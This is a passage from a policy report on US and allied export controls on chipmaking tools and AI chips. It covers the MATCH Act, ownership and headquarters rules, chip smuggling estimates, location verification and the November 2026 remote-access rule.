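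2. **Is the machine, or a chip inside it, a direct product of American technology?** The control board contains a chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment. Since December 2024, any such chip has been enough. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world now counts.
3. **Does the rule cover this type of machine or this buyer?** The rule applies to listed types of equipment going to China, and to a wider range of equipment for certain factories on the Entity List. Suppose this machine is on the list.
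4. **Is the exporting country exempt?** The Netherlands and Japan are, but South Korea isn't.

The South Korean company would therefore need a US licence, which would probably be refused. If a Japanese company had built the same machine in Japan, it would have needed only a Japanese licence. South Korea could gain an exemption by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones.

American officials can't stop a ship from leaving Busan, so they rely on the exporter's fear of losing American parts, software and customers, or of paying a large fine. This threat is strong today because almost nobody can make advanced chip tools without American technology. But the threat also gives toolmakers a reason to look for non-American suppliers.

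### What each ally can do under its own law

CSIS found that American allies can generally add chips and chipmaking tools to their own control lists without waiting for Wassenaar, but have much weaker powers over buyers, uses and services. The table combines these findings with later changes and adds the United Kingdom, which CSIS did not survey.

| Government | Listing items on its own | Naming barred buyers | Controlling unlisted goods by use | Important recent step |
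|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, on public security grounds | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, surveillance | Licences for older immersion machines since 2024 and more measuring tools since 2025 |
| Germany | Yes, on the same EU legal basis | Only through sanctions | Same as the Netherlands | National controls on chip and quantum items in 2024 |
| EU | The Commission updates the common list, and members issue licences | Only through sanctions | Sets the rules for members | Items blocked at Wassenaar added in 2025 |
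| United Kingdom | Yes, by ministerial order | No public list, but officials can warn exporters about a buyer | Weapons of mass destruction, and military use in certain countries, including China | Chip and quantum items added in 2024 |
| Japan | Yes, under a law from 1949 | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Same purposes | Wider controls on military uses since October 2025 |
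| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but more narrowly than the US | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | A separate law restricts transfers of industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Yes, with some controls covering all of China | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Huawei and SMIC added to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025 |

When CSIS published its study, no ally had publicly imposed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had. Taiwan has since imposed them on Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

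China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic weapons. It can now name restricted buyers, target specific countries and apply its rules abroad, which gives it broader powers than most American allies have.

A government that lacks a legal power needs new legislation. If it has the power but chooses not to use it, other governments have to persuade, pay or threaten it. We can often tell which is the case by checking whether the government has used a similar power before.

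Japan's 2019 rule singled out South Korea for stricter licensing, so the Japanese government could probably do the same to China if it chose. The Netherlands had the power to list chipmaking tools well before it did so in 2023. In both cases, the gap seems to result mostly from a lack of will. CSIS leaves open whether the allies were unwilling or American diplomacy was poor.

The EU lacks a proper power to restrict exports to particular end users. It has no equivalent of the US Entity List, so it has to use sanctions, which all 27 members must agree to. A Dutch official can refuse a licence for a listed machine because of who is buying it, but has much less control over the same buyer's order for unlisted parts.

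Servicing is harder to classify. The allies that CSIS surveyed restrict services under export control law only when the services support weapons of mass destruction. American law had a similar limit until October 2022, when the Commerce Department declared that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" such support, which extended its existing rule to American engineers working in Chinese chip factories. Allied governments could try reading their own laws just as broadly, but their courts might not accept it, so a new law would be safer.

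Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, pointed out in 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese controls also did not specifically cover parts for companies in China that make chipmaking equipment. Japanese and Dutch suppliers could therefore help China build the machines that their governments would not let them export there.

### The gap in older lithography machines

The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns. Immersion versions of these machines sharpen the pattern by putting a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer. Factories can make even finer features by exposing the same layer two to four times, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way by 2022.

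| Type of machine | Sales to China | Servicing in China |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet | Blocked since 2019 | None there to service |
| Newer immersion | Dutch licence needed since 2023 | Still allowed |
| Older immersion | Dutch licence needed since 2024, but sales for ordinary chips continue | Still allowed |
| Deep ultraviolet without immersion | Generally no licence needed | Still allowed |

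Licences for older immersion machines depend heavily on who is buying and what the buyer says it will make. A chipmaker could order a machine for car chips and later use it for AI chips, or a company that isn't on a restricted list could buy one for a company that is.

*The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 American Enterprise Institute report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, estimates how many chips the machines could yield. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers bought about 70% of them, or around 90. One machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour could make 2.4 million passes a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could support "several million" wafers a year.

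Their figures do support this as a theoretical maximum. Together the 90 machines could make about 217 million passes. That would be enough for 4.5 to 9 million wafers if the machines handled only the dozen most demanding layers, at two to four passes each, or about 2 million if they handled every step.

But Huawei needs far fewer wafers than that. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and only a fifth of them work, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, at most a twentieth of the estimated capacity. That yield is the lowest the report cites for SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process. Most of the machines are presumably making other chips, and a shortage of something else, such as memory or packaging, may be limiting Huawei. The American Enterprise Institute itself treats both as bottlenecks and puts China's production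 at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led supply chain.

The estimate is therefore good evidence that China already has enough lithography machines to meet Huawei's target, but much weaker evidence that banning new sales would soon reduce China's output of AI chips. ASML is also becoming less dependent on China, which accounted for more than a third of its revenue in 2024. The company expects that share to fall to about 20% this year (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

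Restricting servicing could have a faster effect, because it would affect machines already installed. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Their American competitors can't do this at advanced Chinese factories. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

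ChinaTalk doubts that a servicing ban would stop Chinese chip factories. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines there are Chinese and could work for the factories if ASML left. Parts would be a bigger problem. Lithography machines need replacement lasers, which come mainly from Japan's Gigaphoton and from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. A Beijing company might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised suppliers already copy other parts. China's own etching machines are near the level it needs, but its lithography machines are not, so a ban would probably hurt lithography most.

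The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been testing a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine designed for 28-nanometre chips. The American Enterprise Institute cites such tests as evidence that governments should regulate machines by what they can do instead of what they were designed for. But Western export controls can't stop SMIC from buying Chinese machines, so the tests also suggest that the controls will become less useful over time.

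The report recommends three measures: controls based on a machine's measurable performance, a presumption that governments will refuse sales anywhere in China, and limits on servicing. The first would build on existing lists, which already use overlay (how accurately a machine aligns a chip's layers) to control the best machines. It is hard to choose a threshold that covers machines able to make AI chips without also blocking machines used to make chips for washing machines and cars, since the same model can make both.

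### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both houses of the U.S. Congress introduced versions of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines.

Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor in the House, offered a softer version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares his original bill with that amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

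| Provision | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Lithography covered | All immersion machines, by name | Machines that meet technical entries on the existing American list |
| Applications to sell | Refused | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese factories | Licence required and refused | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
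| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Under the June text, American officials would have 90 days to identify the equipment that China can't make in volume at a comparable standard. Diplomats would start talking to allies immediately. On day 240, officials would either certify that every supplier country had adopted equivalent controls or give Congress a list of those that hadn't. The Commerce Secretary would then have to extend American controls to machines from the listed countries. The options include claiming jurisdiction directly, restricting American components, and removing the exemptions that the Netherlands and Japan now have.

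If Congress passed this text on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027 to act, or 27 October with the extension. An ally that acted later could still regain control over its own exports. But if the United States decided that the ally had then weakened its rules, it would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days of that decision. Foreign companies' existing factories in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

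The deadline creates a familiar problem because Chinese factories would know how long they had to stockpile. If they bought immersion machines at the 2024 rate of about 90 a year, they could receive about 59 in 240 days. Both versions of the bill mention this danger only in the conditions for an extension.

The act would also make it harder for an American president to offer China access to chipmaking equipment in exchange for Chinese limits on AI. ChinaTalk sees this as useful because American negotiators could blame Congress for controls they had no power to relax. It calls the controls "almost immutable", but this is an overstatement, since the law would expire after five years and leave officials to decide much of what it covers.

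**In early December 2026 the bill had not passed.** Its supporters wanted to add it to the defence bill, which Congress aimed to pass by the end of the year. On 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, because a new Congress takes office in January. Gallego still expected enough political support for tighter controls in some form.

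The Dutch government has campaigned hard against the Match Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). The investment bank JP Morgan had just lowered its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the expected restrictions. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in June, partly hoping to persuade Congress that it was already a reliable partner.

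Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest in the dispute, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami.

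The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also called the EU's controls effective and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The leakage claim may be true if he meant smuggling, but it doesn't address Congress's main worry, which is machines that ASML sold and serviced legally.

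### Compulsion or consent

Supporters of compelling allies can point to how slow it has been to rely on their consent. The first Dutch controls on immersion machines took effect 11 months after the American ones, and the Netherlands took another year to extend them to older models. Servicing continues four years after American companies had to stop. Each month of delay helps Chinese factories stockpile and is unfair to the American companies that obeyed their government from the start.

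Pressure can also work on companies whose governments object. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU extended this law to cover them, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they needed the American market more. ASML would probably make the same choice, since it can't build its machines without American parts.

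The most discouraging precedent for forcing allies to follow US export controls is from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and because the new controls mainly threaten the income of a few companies, whereas European leaders thought the pipeline mattered for their security.

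These are fair distinctions, but they apply better to sales than to servicing. American officials can find out fairly easily whether ASML has shipped a machine the size of a bus, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether a technician in Shanghai had received advice from a colleague in Veldhoven. Dutch inspectors could check the company's records, but they have little reason to help enforce an American law that their own government has called unacceptable. The United States also needs its allies for other work in a chip coalition, such as catching smugglers and deciding who may rent computing power.

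A threat is most likely to work when it gives allies a reason to agree to controls, rather than imposing controls without their agreement. The current foreign direct product rule does this by letting a country that adopts equivalent controls keep the right to license its own exports. The United States could offer the Netherlands and Japan a say in setting a common definition of the machines to be controlled, and an exemption for as long as their controls stay equivalent. It would probably have to compensate them as well. To stop China from buying machines during the talks, the allies could agree to pause deliveries of the disputed models for a few months. The Dutch and Japanese governments could do this under their existing laws by delaying licences.

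## Closing the routes around chip controls

Even if all the allies had the same control list, a Chinese AI company on the US Entity List could still use Nvidia's best chips. It could order them through a subsidiary that isn't on the Entity List, pay a trader in Malaysia to ship them on, or rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. Each route works because one set of rules allows something that another forbids.

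### Subsidiaries that aren't on the list

The Entity List names companies one at a time. A listed company can register a new firm in days, while officials may need months to find and add it. An ownership rule addresses this by extending restrictions to companies in which listed parties own more than a set share. However, governments calculate ownership differently.

Harbour Compute is a hypothetical data-centre firm in Singapore. One sanctioned investor owns 30% of it, another owns 25%, and unconnected people own the rest. The firm itself is not on any list.

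- **The US Treasury** adds the two stakes together. Its financial sanctions cover any company in which sanctioned parties own at least half, so at 55% Harbour Compute is frozen out of the American financial system.
- **The EU** also adds them together, and European Commission guidance gives a 30% and a 25% stake as its example. European companies must assume that anything they give Harbour Compute benefits its sanctioned owners, though they can try to show that it doesn't.
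- **The United Kingdom** asks whether any one sanctioned person owns more than half of the company or controls it. British guidance adds stakes together only if the owners act jointly or one controls the other's rights. Otherwise, Harbour Compute is free to trade.

A British bank could therefore process a payment that an American bank would have to block. In other cases, the British rule can be stricter. The table also shows how the US Commerce Department's ownership rule, now suspended, would apply if the owners were on the Entity List.

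| Who owns the company | US Treasury | EU | UK | US Commerce, if its rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed parties with 30% and 25%, acting separately | Restricted | Restricted unless shown otherwise | Not restricted | Restricted |
| The same two parties, voting together by agreement | Restricted | Restricted unless shown otherwise | Restricted | Restricted |
| One listed party with 30%, which appoints most directors | Not automatically restricted | Restricted unless shown otherwise | Restricted | Not automatically restricted |

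A common rule would need to add stakes together, as the Americans do, and also cover control, as the British do. Adding stakes is easy once an exporter has the ownership records. Control is harder to judge, since it may depend on a private agreement or a family relationship. But a rule based on ownership alone is easy to evade, because a listed company can sell shares to a friend until it holds only 49%.

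A similar mismatch existed inside the US government until 2025. The Treasury's sanctions extended to companies that sanctioned parties owned, while the Commerce Department's Entity List generally did not. In September 2025 the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, tried to end this with a measure usually called the affiliates rule. The rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, automatically applies the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which one or more listed entities own at least 50%.

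The rule made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* explains that an exporter with reason to think a customer has a listed owner, but no way to establish the size of the stake, has to resolve the question, get a licence or find an applicable exception. The same duty applies to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, so a South Korean toolmaker might have to investigate its customers' shareholders too.

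The Affiliates Rule is expensive to comply with because it covers much more than chips. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) calls it a "historic expansion" of the regulations. According to Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), even farm exporters whose goods are on no specific control list would have to screen their customers' owners. Privacy law or Chinese law may also prevent customers from handing over their ownership records.

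The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that the suspension followed talks between Trump and Xi in South Korea, where China agreed to suspend new restrictions on rare earths and magnets. During the suspension, the Entity List's restrictions generally don't apply to an unlisted subsidiary that is legally distinct from its listed parent, though the link is still a reason for exporters to be cautious.

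The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks.

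The affiliates rule will return in January unless Washington acts again. An exporter signing a contract in December for delivery in February can't tell whether the rule will apply. Because of this uncertainty, companies have to pay for screening systems they may not need. Washington would also struggle to persuade allies to copy a rule that it keeps suspending as part of its trade talks with Beijing.

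### A test based on headquarters

The suspension matters less for advanced chips than it seems to, because another American rule restricts them based on where a company is headquartered. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia, even if the parent is not on the Entity List.

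The US government accidentally left exporters unsure whether this rule was still in force. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger set of worldwide chip controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, without making clear what happened to the older licence requirement inside it. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied, though genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had.

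The headquarters test can miss a firm like Harbour Compute. Suppose its two listed investors are Chinese but its headquarters are in Singapore. Neither investor has a majority, so the firm may have no Chinese ultimate parent. While the affiliates rule is suspended, an exporter could conclude that neither test restricts the firm. The affiliates rule would restrict it because the two stakes add up to 55%.

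Ownership tests don't catch a front company that has no ownership link to the real buyer. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Huawei was not known to own any part of Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and the US put it on the Entity List in January 2025. To catch such a case, the chipmaker has to check what a design is for as well as who owns the designer.

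### Resale through third countries

Before November 2026, an exporter could send Nvidia's best chips to most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia without an American licence. American law required a licence to re-export them to China, but Singapore says it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A trader there could therefore break American law without breaking Singapore's export law.

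Singapore can still prosecute traders for lying, and in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers were worth about $390 million and had gone to Malaysia. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or tranship American AI chips. This brought Malaysian law closer to American law, but officials still have to find undeclared shipments.

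American court records show how resale works. In October 2025, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips using false paperwork. In a New York indictment from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three people linked to the server maker Supermicro used a company in Southeast Asia to divert servers to China, and left dummy servers in a warehouse for inspectors to count. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers.

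These cases can't tell us how many chips get through. The main estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion of Nvidia chips | None given |
| Epoch AI | Total to the end of 2025 | Computing power of 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

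The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a very wide range because it worked largely from press reports about individual smugglers. We can't subtract its figure from Epoch AI's to get the number for 2025, because one is in chips and the other is in computing power.

The Financial Times estimate provides a rough check on the think tank's central figure for 2024. The newspaper found servers with eight B200s selling in China for up to about $490,000. If all the money had gone on these servers, $1 billion would have bought roughly 16,000 B200s, with the computing power of about 37,000 H100s. At that pace, China would receive the equivalent of nearly 150,000 H100s a year. This is close to the think tank's figure, although the newspaper's $1 billion is a minimum and the mix of chips is a guess.

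Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 H100s, is large enough to matter for a limit on AI development. At the speeds used earlier, that many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU AI Act's threshold. However, smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers who could not combine them for one training run.

The most direct remedy is to require a licence for the first sale. The United States has now done this for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers unusually risky (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need these licences if the required reports are made.

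The burden falls mainly on honest local buyers. A Malaysian cloud company now has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor nearby can receive the same chips without one. Meanwhile, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in July lets the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies get advanced chips without a licence. Smugglers may also move to a sixth country, as traders did when governments tried to stop sanctioned goods from reaching Russia.

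### Putting the ban in the sales contract

The EU has tried to control where its goods go after export by regulating sales contracts. Since March 2024, European exporters of certain goods have had to include a clause that forbids the buyer to re-export them to Russia. The rule covers aviation goods, firearms and items on the common high-priority list, which includes integrated circuits. It doesn't apply to sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of one must tell its national authorities.

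The Commission's model clause also has the buyer promise to do its best to stop later buyers from sending the goods to Russia. Since December 2024, a similar duty has applied when European companies license the know-how for making high-priority goods.

A clause like this could be useful for chips because it doesn't require the buyer's country to adopt chip controls. A buyer that signs the promise while planning to break it may be committing fraud, which is already a crime almost everywhere. Singapore's case depends on alleged lies to suppliers, so a written promise about the final destination would give prosecutors better evidence.

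The financial threat is weaker. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 chips for $30 million and can resell them in China for $45 million. The contract sets a penalty of half the purchase price, and there is a one-in-four chance that the seller discovers the resale and collects the money. The expected penalty is then $3.75 million, against a profit of $15 million. The penalty would have to be $60 million, twice the purchase price, to cancel the profit, and some courts would refuse to enforce a penalty that large. The trader might also be a shell company with no assets to collect.

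Losing access to future chips would probably worry an established cloud company more than a fine would. Sellers would need to share the names of buyers that broke their promises, or a trader cut off by one seller could buy from another. Sellers would also need an incentive to look for breaches, because investigations cost them money and can lose them customers.

We don't know how well the European clauses work. Western parts continued to reach Russia after the EU introduced them, but more might have arrived without them. A chip version would have the advantage that a $30,000 processor, unlike a 50-cent circuit, can be authenticated over a network.

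### Chips that show where they are

The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would use this advantage. As introduced, the bill gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department would also study further security features, which might help verify a treaty.

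One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sent the number, the round trip was at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres from the server.

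A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a query sent from Singapore. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. Disguising the chip's internet address with a private network wouldn't help either. To make the chip seem closer, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put it on a computer near Singapore that answers in its place.

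This could be a large improvement on counting boxes. The dummy servers in the New York case would have failed the test because they contained no working chips with the right keys. The checks would also be cheap compared with sending inspectors to hundreds of data centres. In late 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can help data-centre owners track where their chips are, which suggests that at least some existing chips could be checked without new hardware.

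A failed check does not prove smuggling, however. A chip might be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. Officials would need to set a deadline for the owner to explain and a procedure for inspecting the site. Until they did, a smuggler could keep diverted chips offline, and the only consequence would be losing the next shipment.

Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip that reports its location does other things. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and cited American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Publishing the code and letting buyers' governments test it could help. A check that reveals only a chip's distance from a server also exposes much less than one that reveals its exact coordinates.

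The bill's biggest limitation is that a location check can't show who is using the chip. If a chip is in the country listed on its export papers, such as Malaysia, it passes even if the person using it is in Shanghai.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it can be to tell the routes apart. It emerged in 2023 from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games company. It then bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers included Chinese companies that used the chips remotely.

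The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped China get around the controls. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating possible breaches of local law. In December 2025 Bloomberg put the company's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion or more. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. These figures may cover different periods, and a deal isn't the same as a delivery, so they don't show that the chips went missing.

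The table separates the public evidence on each question from the suspicion.

| Question | Public evidence | Suspicion | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls Megaspeed? | It is registered in Singapore. Nvidia says it has no Chinese shareholders. | Chinese interests still control it. | With a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, it would have needed licences for its advanced chips. |
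| Where are the chips? | Nvidia says its visits found no diversion. | Some went to China. | Sending them there without a licence would break American law. |
| Who uses them? | Customers include Chinese companies. | The purpose was to get around the controls. | Renting chips to them was generally legal before November 2026. |

Nvidia's statements are useful evidence, but the company earned billions from the sales. A visit can confirm only that chips were present that day, and only if the visitors checked that the servers were real. However, none of the reports establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. In mid-November 2026, Johnson was still writing that some of the chips "may have been" sent to China, and described an executive as under scrutiny for possible links to the Chinese government.

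Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while Nvidia treats it as a Singaporean one. This matters legally because the American rules depend on where a company has its headquarters. Investigators would need to establish who appoints Megaspeed's directors, who funded it and who can tell its managers what to do. They could establish where the chips are more directly, by comparing the serial numbers in Nvidia's sales records with those on the chips in each data centre.

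Even if investigators cleared Megaspeed on both ownership and location, Chinese companies would still have been able to use thousands of chips that they couldn't legally import. The American government tried to close this gap in November.

### Renting chips instead of importing them

American export controls did not originally cover remote access to chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that officials decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Malaysian data centre could therefore legally rent a Chinese company chips that exporters could not legally ship to that company.

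The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) says the bill would give the Commerce Department explicit power to require licences for remote access and punish violations.

The November rule works less directly, by controlling the chips that go into a data centre instead of the computing service it provides. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will be used in a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Under American export law, being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, so an exporter cannot use its refusal to ask questions as a defence.

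According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 333 B200s. Data centres that share work as a single network count as one.

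The table applies the rule to four invented orders, none from a Chinese-owned operator. It counts only the chips that would serve Chinese companies.

| Order | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the users? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 B200s for a Japanese-owned data centre in Malaysia | Yes | No |
| 1,000 B200s for a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan | No | Yes |
| 1,000 B200s for an American-owned data centre in Malaysia | No, but reporting is required | Yes |
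| 300 B200s for an American-owned data centre in Japan | No | No |

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories all have to check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau. A Malaysian operator would therefore have to check whether a Singaporean customer has a Chinese parent company, and the exporter would have to ask the operator what it had found.

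The rule also tightens the checks that factories must make on chip designs. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and it now has fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that faces chip licensing. This might help in cases such as Sophgo's, where an ownership check would have found nothing.

Press accounts differ on who has 90 days to comply. New chip shipments needed licences immediately, although Johnson reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days. The remote access restrictions apply to data centres anywhere that serve companies from embargoed countries, but Johnson describes them as covering data centres located in those countries.

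| Who or what | When the requirement applies |
|---|---|
| New shipments to data centres above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
| New shipments to the five named countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Shipments already on their way | Up to 30 days' grace, if they meet certain conditions |
| Data centres already serving companies from embargoed countries above the threshold | Licence needed within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |

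A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants next year's chips, but much less so for one that already has all it needs. The rule also makes claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and operators that relied on the old official opinions may well challenge them.

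The threshold leaves considerable computing power available. At the speeds used earlier, 760 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months. That would not produce a leading model in late 2026, but like any fixed compute limit, the threshold will allow more capable models as training gets more efficient. Lowering it would bring many more ordinary cloud customers under the rule.

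The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The government says they don't pose the same security threat, and the exemption spares online shops and social media companies. But the same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model overnight. An operator would need a way to tell these uses apart, and cloud companies generally promise not to look at what their customers are doing. Contracts could require customers to accept checks on power use or network traffic, though some would object.

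*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security must enforce. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The Treasury has also led the AI talks with China, so it might be tempted to trade the rule away, as Washington did with the affiliates rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

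Data-centre companies in Southeast Asia would lose Chinese customers if these routes were closed. Those customers could switch to Chinese chips, which would give Huawei the foreign sales it needs to improve its products. American officials might accept that risk because Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, but this reason gets weaker as Huawei's output grows.

A Chinese company could also stay below the threshold by renting from several operators. Suppose it rents 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected data centres that have no other customers from embargoed countries. Each data centre is below the threshold, and its operator would not know about the other nine. Together they provide 3,000 chips, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model, but the company could easily use the chips to run copies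 of a finished one.

To see the total, a government would need each operator to report its large customers, their ultimate parent companies and the computing power they rent. The US already requires some of this information for chip exports to China itself. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires licence applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, and requires recipients of the chips to screen out unauthorised customers. Extending such reports to data centres in other countries would expose confidential business information, so Singapore and Malaysia would probably want to collect the reports themselves. They would then have to agree on what counts as a large customer and share the customers' names, because the ten data centres might be in ten different countries.

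## Enforcing shared controls across borders

If ten countries adopted the same reporting rule for data centres, ten separate agencies would enforce it. Some would have hundreds of investigators and others only a few, and smugglers would soon learn which agencies were weak.

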